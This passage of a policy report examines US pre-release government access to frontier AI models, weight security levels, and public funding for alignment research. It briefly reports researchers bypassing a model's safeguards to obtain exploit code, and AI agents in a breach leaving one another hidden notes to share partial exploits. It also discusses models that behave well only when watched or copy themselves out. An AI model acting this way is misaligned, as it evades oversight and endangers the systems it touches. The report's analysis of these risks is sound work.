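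The government has gone further on operational use than the reports have. On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum tells agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". This doesn't necessarily mean access before public release, but an agency that already has a model for testing could easily start using it for other work.

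### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, to use its full title, sets out this process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold on it.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models cross the threshold. The order calls these "covered frontier models". Developers can ask about a model while they are still building it.
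3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". The terms must cover confidentiality, security, intellectual property and how the government may use the model.
4. The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. These partners get the model early, mainly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.
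5. The developer releases the model more widely. The order says that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or preclearance for new models.

The 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, not when it goes on sale, though press accounts often confuse the two. The law firm Fenwick's guide, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, notes that the public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last.

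Only part of the process is voluntary. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the technology think tank Abundance Institute. He says a company can decline to hand over its model but can't decline the label, which the NSA assigns using a test the company can't see or contest.

The order doesn't name CAISI, which several of the reports want to strengthen, and only requires the lead agencies to consult CAISI's parent, NIST. One reason may be that CAISI has less capacity than the NSA. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models. That probably understates CAISI's abilities, but tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters compound.

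The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so under the order's wording, a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony in May, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called the shorter 30-day period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying releases. Thirty days is still about twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1, though a longer window does not guarantee that evaluators get the information they need.

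### The framework nobody outside can read

The order left the details to a framework due by 1 August. A White House official said the framework was finished on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the administration showed it only to selected companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the rules.

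Most of what is known comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The government asked for versions as close to launch as possible, and officials from several agencies conduct the review. Submitted models stay in high-security environments that log access in detail.

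The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models. The government can still test these after release, but by then attackers have them too. Some makers of open models worry that customers will prefer closed models because those look government-approved.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the text (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, officials declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement struck in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of the withheld documents, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July.

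One legal ground for withholding the framework is an exemption for classified information. But in August The Next Web reported that only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, not the framework. Either that report was wrong or somebody has since classified at least part of the document. The technical thresholds may need to stay secret, since a published test would help developers train models to score just below the threshold. There is less obvious reason to keep the rules on deadlines, permitted uses and the choice of partners secret.

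Allied governments also don't know whether the framework lets them have early access. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other states. This matters most to Britain, because UK AISI tests many American models before release.

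### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

Three days later the Commerce Department issued an export order requiring Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

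The cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with access to them and to Amazon's report could check the claims.

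Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more requests that are harmless. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW cites a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, tied the decision to security commitments Anthropic had made.

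The US government had early access to Fable 5. In the weeks before launch, it helped test the safeguards along with UK AISI and several private organisations, for thousands of hours in total. Either those tests missed Amazon's technique or nobody thought it serious, so pre-release testing gave neither the government nor the company much certainty about what would happen after launch.

Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how bad a bypass must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates bypasses by how much they add to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much skill they need, and how easy they are to find. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first criterion.

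Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. These would help evaluators, but it is hard to know how freely Anthropic made the promises, since its best product had just been switched off.

### GPT-5.6 and the pause on code-breaking

OpenAI was next. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it does not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

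By the autumn the government was asking about research as well as releases. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that the labs thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so. The NSA feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the labs to pause it.

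VandeHei found it unclear whether all three companies complied. But a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post on 7 December, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two unnamed people who say that all three paused their work. Anthropic's had reportedly been on hold since October and Google's since November.

The same people say the NSA is considering stricter rules. Researchers in AI companies would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, commercial users would find it harder to look for weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance rule could hurt the labs because it would shut out their many foreign researchers.

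A first look at research findings would be a form of internal access. It goes well beyond Executive Order 14409, which covers models that a company is preparing to release. Encryption may be an exceptional case. Altman said in December that the government was right to decide who sees what in this field because of its strong interest in encryption. But this is also the first publicly known case in which the government has used its knowledge of unreleased work to influence what the labs study.

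### Is it a licence?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that voluntary access has become licensing. The administration sets the standard, decides who gets a model early and tells companies when they may release it, without a law from Congress. Conner argues that these steps together create a licence, though none does so alone, because every company has seen what happened to Anthropic.

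People who usually disagree with the Center, a left-leaning think tank, have reached the same conclusion. A post from the Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done* (2026), called the order a de facto involuntary regime. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the limits on GPT-5.6 as evidence that the government was not singling Anthropic out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected less to licensing than to this version, which it called arbitrary and after the fact.

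Early access can also be read as the least intrusive way to prepare defences. Models like Mythos can find thousands of unknown software flaws faster than people can fix them, so defenders need to start before attackers do. Anthropic had already taken this approach with Mythos Preview, sharing it with about 150 organisations instead of releasing it. A government can add knowledge of its own networks and of which hospitals or utilities are most exposed. The White House called the order a "common-sense approach" to working with industry, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

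Some critics think the order is too weak. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the benchmark as a foundation for compulsory review but criticizes the order for ruling out such review. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer doesn't take part.

The order's text fits the milder reading, but the administration's use of its other powers fits the licensing reading better. The strongest evidence is a Politico report, cited by Bove, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Those requests probably came before the export controls. If so, Anthropic refused and the government then compelled it. OpenAI received its own request within two weeks of the controls and agreed.

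There is less evidence about what has happened since. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models," but doesn't name them or give reasons. VandeHei likens the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime, but also praises its work on encryption as smart and proactive. If a company declined a request, released its model anyway and suffered no penalty, that would be good evidence that the scheme is voluntary.

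The legal basis for a licence is also doubtful. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to do so. Export controls offered a way round this. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government did not publish the export controls directive. The government lifted the controls after eighteen days, which left little time for a court to test them.

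Several critics do want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic supports such a power if a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Conner would let the president temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overrule the decision. The critics object mainly to secrecy and discretion, so a published law might satisfy them even if it gave officials more power than the order does.

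### What early access could cost

Early government access has caused little direct disruption so far. The two known interruptions lasted 18 and 12 days, and both companies still had older models to sell. RANE warns that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, which would matter most in a race. But a company can still use a model internally and train the next one while the launch is delayed.

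The benefit may also be modest. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models lag behind closed ones by four to seven months, so defenders who get a closed model one month before the public would have five to eight months to prepare before attackers can download an equally good one. The extra month is worth more if attackers can get past a new model's safeguards on the day of release, because defenders would otherwise have no head start. Under the order, the first 30 days of access go to the government, so a hospital benefits from them only if officials pass on what they learn.

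Officials who discover a software flaw while testing a model have a reason not to report it. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and it can't use a flaw for spying once everyone has fixed it. Keeping flaws secret is risky, though, because the tools that exploit them can leak. In 2017 criminals and hostile states obtained a leaked hacking tool, widely attributed to the NSA, that exploited a flaw in Windows. The WannaCry attack used it to disrupt hospitals and companies around the world. Executive Order 14409 sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute fixes, but it doesn't require the NSA to report what it finds while testing a company's model.

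The encryption episode is mixed evidence on whether the NSA would hoard flaws. The NSA warned the public in early December, sooner than the companies expected, and published advice on moving to stronger encryption. But private talks had been going on since the summer. The NSA may have spent those months checking the results and preparing the advice, or it may have waited because it valued the secret, and outsiders can't tell which. A deadline for passing flaws to the clearinghouse, with someone outside the NSA approving any exceptions, would make hoarding less likely.

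**Favouritism** could affect both the companies that build models and those that receive them early. A bank or security firm that gets a new model early has an advantage over its competitors, yet the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Conner imagines an administration giving its own party a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that an administration that controls a developer's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to security.

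Anthropic's case gives this concern some basis. The Defense Department had already labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The export controls may be unrelated to that dispute, and even Conner allows that they may have been legitimate. But the directive is unpublished, so outsiders can't rule out a connection.

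The third danger is **using the model first**. An agency with a month's lead could use a model to attack foreign networks before their owners have any comparable defence. Supporters of a stronger military might see this as a benefit, but allies whose software has the same flaws would not. The order requires limits on how agencies use their access, but those limits are presumably in the unpublished framework. A rule that testers may only test would keep access for testing from turning into access for operations.

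Testing before release still looks low-regret if the government publishes rules of this sort. It would help most against misuse and have little downside if AI progress were slow. It would help much less against a model that escapes its developer's control, because companies submit nearly finished models that their staff may have used for months. According to OpenAI's account, relayed by Nolan, the agents behind the Hugging Face breach started leaving one another notes in an internal software repository in early May, while working on tests of an unreleased model. The notes grew into a kind of message board for sharing partial exploits. A review in the last 30 days before launch would probably have come too late to catch this.

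The framework may touch on this problem. According to an Axios report that Nolan cites, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the company's own staff. That would be an unusual restriction on internal use, but it would still apply only at the end of development. Rosen and Covino's proposal for access to internal models would address the problem better, but it would also expose more of a company's secrets. The Congressional Research Service already warns that sensitive details of models held in federal systems could attract attackers. If companies hand over copies of their models instead of giving officials remote access, each copy gives thieves another place to steal the weights.

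## What does it take to secure model weights?

Every copy of a model's weights needs protection because a thief could use it almost at once without paying for the expensive training run that produced it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND (2024), cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole either model would have needed only its architecture, which they might have worked out from the weights, and chips to run it. Running it would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and they could have used it without restrictions or monitoring. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, citing leaks at Meta and the French company Mistral.

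Anthropic, IFP and others have since adopted RAND's terms for describing security. Their proposals are therefore easy to compare, but their agreement on what good security looks like comes largely from one study.

### Attackers, routes and levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and with their help listed 38 ways to get closer to a model's weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting flaws in software or stealing passwords. Others involve compromising suppliers, finding forgotten copies on less secure machines, using eavesdropping equipment or breaking into buildings. Attackers can also bribe or threaten employees, or get their own people hired. Most of these methods have precedents in real attacks, and a strong defense against one does little to make up for gaps elsewhere.

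RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security tools, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
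| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

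The last two rows can both involve the same intelligence agency. SL4 is meant to stop the kind of operation that a leading state can run more than 100 times a year, and SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that state cares about most.

Experts disagree about the upper levels, and limits on how fast data can leave show why. A one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second, but almost 12 days at one megabyte a second. The slower rate is still enough for a rack that produces 100,000 tokens a second, so the limit would hardly affect users. But an attacker who controlled 1,000 racks, each limited to that rate, could copy the model in about 17 minutes. Limits are also harder to apply in training, when researchers need to move large files. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

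The experts disagreed even more about how much security is enough. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Public evidence can't settle this because, according to the national-security experts, the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible with existing products, and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. RAND's 2026 design for a secure data centre, which it thinks could be built now, changes that judgement only for running trained models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware. A company that waits until a model seems dangerous will probably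 be too late to put these measures in place.

### How secure are the labs?

No lab publicly states its security level. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guesses that most frontier labs are finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. IFP says AI companies cannot currently prevent well-resourced states from stealing their weights. Harris and Harris said much the same in 2025, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. These judgements come mostly from people who want more spending on security, but little in the companies' own documents contradicts them.

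Anthropic publishes the most detail. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 protections, which include measures against weight theft. Its earlier plans for these measures, described on its policy page, included requiring several people to approve any access to the weights, making permissions temporary, and using fake weights to catch intruders. But also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state, who are among the people most able to steal a model.

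Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that once AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research, developers will probably need security close to SL4. But this is an industry-wide recommendation, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, Anthropic would have paused development if it could not implement the required protections. Anthropic now argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

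Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, objects that in their 2025 policies Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI made no concrete security commitments for models with comparable dangers.

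Anthropic's timetable suggests that security may arrive late. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (Anthropic, 2026) says AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, but the company's target for a major hardening of its systems is July 2027. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon, but it had put less effort into the matching physical security.

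### What governments could supply

Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind competitors that don't. Both are reasons for common rules or subsidies. Governments can also provide some things that companies can't buy.

One requirement is threat intelligence. If most serious state attacks stay secret, a company that relies on public reports will prepare for the wrong ones. Nevo wants intelligence agencies to collect information on plots against AI systems, and wants faster security clearances so that company staff can see it. Nevo also wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises, using methods that commercial testers cannot copy.

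Governments could also help companies vet staff. Nevo proposes a screening process for people with access to sensitive systems, and admits that this may require exceptions to employment law. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent. A check on finances and foreign contacts would exclude fewer AI researchers than a citizenship requirement, but it would miss more spies.

IFP wants CAISI and the NSA to write guidelines for reaching SL4 or SL5, and work on security standards has begun. In July 2026 NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which examines threats and security gaps in AI data centres. The law firm Wiley describes the draft as voluntary and as groundwork for later guidelines (*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, 2026). The president's June 2026 memorandum also mentions data-centre security. A separate RAND study sets out ways to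 make companies comply, including government enforcement, a condition for selling AI to federal agencies, and certification by an industry group. The federal-sales condition looks the easiest to introduce, but it would not bind a lab that could do without government customers.

Delay will make standards more expensive to meet. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that security features are simpler and cheaper to include when a data centre is first built. Companies are building very quickly, and many of the new sites will be outside the West, where IAPS thinks they will be especially vulnerable.

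The most ambitious request is for a secure government facility. IFP would start with a prototype built to SL4 or SL5, partly from equipment donated by companies. It could be used for sensitive government work, for testing models that might try to escape, and for holding a company's weights in an emergency. IFP cites estimates of $37–50 million for a first version and $277–345 million for a larger one. Nevo thinks full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions.

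The emergency role is the least convincing. Moving the weights helps only if nobody has already stolen them and the company deletes or secures every other copy. The company would also have to withdraw the model from most customers, since a small facility could not serve them all. IFP's proposal would be stronger if it specified who could order the move and who would pay for the lost sales.

Government help doesn't guarantee safety either. RAND includes several US intelligence agencies among its examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

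### How much time does protection gain?

Securing the weights of a closed model delays others in getting an equally good one. How long the delay lasts depends on how far behind they are and whether they can catch up without stealing anything.

They can do so partly by distillation, which means asking a model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. This needs only ordinary customer access, so securing the weights doesn't stop it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic listed illicit distillation among the misuse it had recently disrupted, and one case involved its most capable class of models. In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic says distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, though not level with them.

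IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, and cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would widen the gap by about seven months. UK AISI estimates a shorter lag for open-weight models. IFP says AI's cyber abilities double roughly every five months, which gives a rough idea of the difference in cyber ability those leads represent.

| Assumption | Lead | Growth in cyber abilities over that time |
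|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's estimate for open-weight models | 4–7 months | 1.7–2.6 times |
| IFP's estimate of the current lag | 8 months | 3 times |
| The same, with distillation stopped | 15 months | 8 times |
| IFP's best case, which also needs tighter chip controls | over 24 months | over 28 times |

If a developer is eight months ahead of a rival, a rival that steals its new model on the day it is finished saves all eight months. Stealing it three months later saves five months, and stealing it after eight months saves almost nothing. Security therefore matters most for new models, and a company could reasonably spend much less on guarding old ones. RAND sees no value in securing copies of a model that its developer has released openly.

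The seven-month figure for distillation deserves some caution because American companies benefit from rules against it. If it is right, blocking distillation would add nearly as much time as today's whole lead. It would also make securing weights more important, because a rival that cannot distil a model has more reason to steal it, and a longer lead makes each theft more valuable. IFP recommends guidelines on blocking distillation and legal protection for companies that share information about it, which would cost far less than an SL5 data centre.

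Outsiders can't distil a model that a company uses only internally, because they never see its outputs. Theft is then the main shortcut, so weight security probably matters most for the unreleased models that companies use to automate their own research. IFP expects foreign states to prioritize stealing a model that could do all of that research, since they could use it to train their own models. If such a model doubled the pace of progress, an eight-month lead would equal 16 months of progress at today's pace, enough for cyber abilities to grow about ninefold.

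The value of protecting weights therefore depends heavily on how AI develops. In a close race between states, protection could decide who leads, but it could also increase tension if a government that can no longer see what a rival is building assumes the worst. If progress is slow, an eight-month lead matters mostly to the company's shareholders. If leading developers release their weights anyway, most of the spending on security is wasted.

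Securing model weights only delays misuse. In August, IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare. Such a delay helps only if defenders use it to fix software or stockpile medical supplies. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, adds that the cost of reproducing an ability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, so more and more groups will find it worth acquiring.

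### What does security cost?

Strict security could slow research. RAND expects SL4 to reduce convenience and productivity much more than the levels below it do. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable.

Suppose stricter security slows a company's research by 10%. After a year, the company is about 1.2 months behind where it would have been. If one theft would wipe out an eight-month lead, the measures are worth the delay if they reduce the yearly chance of theft by more than 15 percentage points. The threshold is 30 points for a four-month lead and 8 points for a 15-month lead. This calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, so it understates the case for security. The 10% is a guess, and Anthropic's October update on its prototypes gives no figure.

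Nevo replies that governments and companies can develop the tools now, without slowing anyone down, and decide later whether to use them. This is a good argument for research, standards and a prototype, but a weaker one for buildings and staff, which take years to prepare. Also, if a company waits for proof that a model is dangerous before securing it, someone may already have copied it.

Security could also leave **fewer outsiders able to examine models**. An isolated network with a short list of approved users is hard to reconcile with the employee-like access that METR now has at Anthropic. RAND offers a partial solution. Most people who work with a model never need to copy its weights, so they can use restricted software that lets them run experiments but not take the model away. Evaluators could also work inside a secure facility. Both options seem workable for ordinary testing, but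 strict limits would most hamper researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they need to get much more data out of it. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on government support for outside evaluators by 15 December 2026.

The third drawback is **more power for insiders**. If a company closely guards a very capable model and uses it only internally, a few executives could have abilities that nobody else can match or inspect. IFP lists this concentration of power among the risks of automated research, though it calls the risk speculative. A state-owned facility would instead give that power to whoever controls the state.

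Defenders of strong security can reply that good controls also restrict insiders. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry include restrictions and monitoring that even a chief executive could not bypass. These rely on much the same technology as stopping spies, since requiring two people to approve any access also prevents one person from misusing the model. But a chief executive can usually replace the second person, so the reply is convincing only if somebody outside the company can check the controls. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this recommendation unilaterally either.

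AI systems are becoming insiders too. Anthropic wants complete records of its internal AI development by January 2027, partly to detect misbehavior by its own models. The barriers that stop a spy from copying weights should also make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers. But companies rely on these models to write much of their code, so they can't simply lock the models out of the systems that guard the weights.

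## Why do security strategies fund alignment and interpretability research?

People can't keep AI systems out of all important work, so they need some reason to expect those systems to behave as intended. Alignment and interpretability research is meant to provide that reason. Much of the early interest in it came from people who feared that AI would escape human control. Defence officials have since taken it up because commanders can't plan around a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

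The AI Action Plan of July 2025 justifies its item on interpretability, control and robustness in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense. The passage says technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. *Seven key features of Trump’s AI plan*, from the advocacy group ARI, calls unpredictability "unacceptable" in defence and intelligence work.

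### From safety to assurance

Official use of the word "trustworthy" has changed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had it in the title, next to "safe" and "secure", but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service has since noted an apparent shift in federal policy, from safety concerns such as encoding human values in AI to protecting AI from cyberattacks and other outside threats. The Action Plan, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments, uses "trustworthy" in a passage about how AI must be free from ideological bias, and gives no technical definition.

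The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, provided the technical definitions. It doesn't use the words "safety" or "alignment". It requires security agencies to adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it groups these requirements under "assurance", which in engineering means evidence that a system will do its job. The table applies each of the four requirements to an imaginary model that plans supply convoys.

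| Word | Official definition, in short | What the convoy planner must do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Find workable routes every time on familiar roads | It may fail on unfamiliar ones |
| Robust | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Cope with destroyed bridges and false reports | It may pursue the wrong goal very competently |
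| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Put drivers' safety ahead of speed when told to | It may serve a thief just as well |
| Controllable | People can monitor it and take corrective action | Let staff see, change and stop its plans | Staff may not recognise a bad plan |

Steerability comes closest to alignment because it concerns what the model pursues, while reliability and robustness concern how well it performs. A model that behaved well only because it expected people to catch any misbehavior could pass tests of all four, then misbehave once it thought nobody was watching.

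The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that withdraws its product during a war, but it could also delay a developer's urgent fix for a dangerous flaw.

### What AI Forge wants to find out

AI Forge is a programme that the Action Plan asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Its first research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), sets out 15 challenges, five each on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. The agenda draws on a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

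DARPA wants interpretability research to identify what causes a model's decisions, not just what correlates with them. Suppose a model flags missile launchers in satellite pictures, and researchers find an internal signal that rises whenever it does so. If they suppress the signal and the model stops flagging launchers, the signal helps cause its decisions. If the signal responds to snow, because most launchers in the training pictures stood in snow, a commander learns in advance that the model may fail in a desert.

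The control challenges include two ways a model can end up with the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, the developers reward the wrong thing. For example, if they train the convoy planner on punctuality, it may learn to cancel difficult deliveries. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns something that works in training but fails elsewhere. The planner might always choose the shortest road because that was also the safest road in training. DARPA wants models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask for help when the stakes are high. It also wants sandboxes designed for AI agents that may not be trustworthy, where only the riskiest actions need a person's approval in advance.

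The research questions have therefore changed much less than the official vocabulary. DARPA's agenda covers misalignment, deception and "goal drift", all familiar from alignment research. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reprints a letter from the programme's manager, Matthew Marge, calls the project a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use. The project can be supported both by people who fear rogue AI and by people who want dependable weapons.

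### How much money is there?

Most of the official commitments don't specify an amount of funding. The Action Plan's item gives no figure, although ARI described it as a call for "major investment". NSPM-11 directs agencies to prioritise research on the four qualities in the table, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress would have to provide any new money.

For AI Forge, DARPA told universities to expect several awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. The programme's website, which a contractor runs, gives a first-round cap of $1.5 million per project, excluding cloud computing. If "several" means five to ten awards a year, the programme would cost $7.5–15 million a year at that cap, plus computing. In August 2026 the site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects, so almost all of this money had only been promised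 at that point.

Britain has awarded more, with about £27 million going to 60 projects in the first round of UK AISI's Alignment Project, an average of £450,000 each. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Among the winners, the non-profit LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems aligned, and two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

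Much of the £27 million isn't British public money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists £5.6 million from OpenAI. That leaves at most about £21 million from governments, and less after subtracting contributions from Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon and several philanthropic funds. The same press release announced a second round for the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's website for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. UK AISI's *Grants* describes an existing scheme, the Challenge Fund, which pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project for AI security research in general.

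| Commitment | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None named | Recommended, and led to AI Forge |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | None named | Ordered, if Congress provides money |
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round | No active projects in August 2026 |
| UK Alignment Project | About £27 million, partly private | Awarded to 60 projects |

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American philanthropic grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced plans to award about $40 million for technical AI safety research within five months. The British fund is slightly smaller, at roughly $36 million.

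Companies probably spend far more, though they don't publish comparable figures. Fifty researchers at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, excluding computing. The whole British fund would pay for 1,000 rented GPUs for about 16 months at the $3 an hour per GPU assumed earlier.

Public money is therefore more useful for work that companies neglect than for work they already do. DARPA says its challenges are underfunded because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. This seems only partly right, since companies lose customers when their agents misbehave, and they already study interpretability and sandboxes. The argument fits Britain's economics and training-theory projects better. The American programme's best candidates for public money are probably the challenges involving classified networks or military enemies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also asked for work on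 neglected problems, and quoted a researcher who suggested interactions between several AI systems. AI Forge has a challenge on such interactions, though it concentrates on agents that an enemy has taken over.

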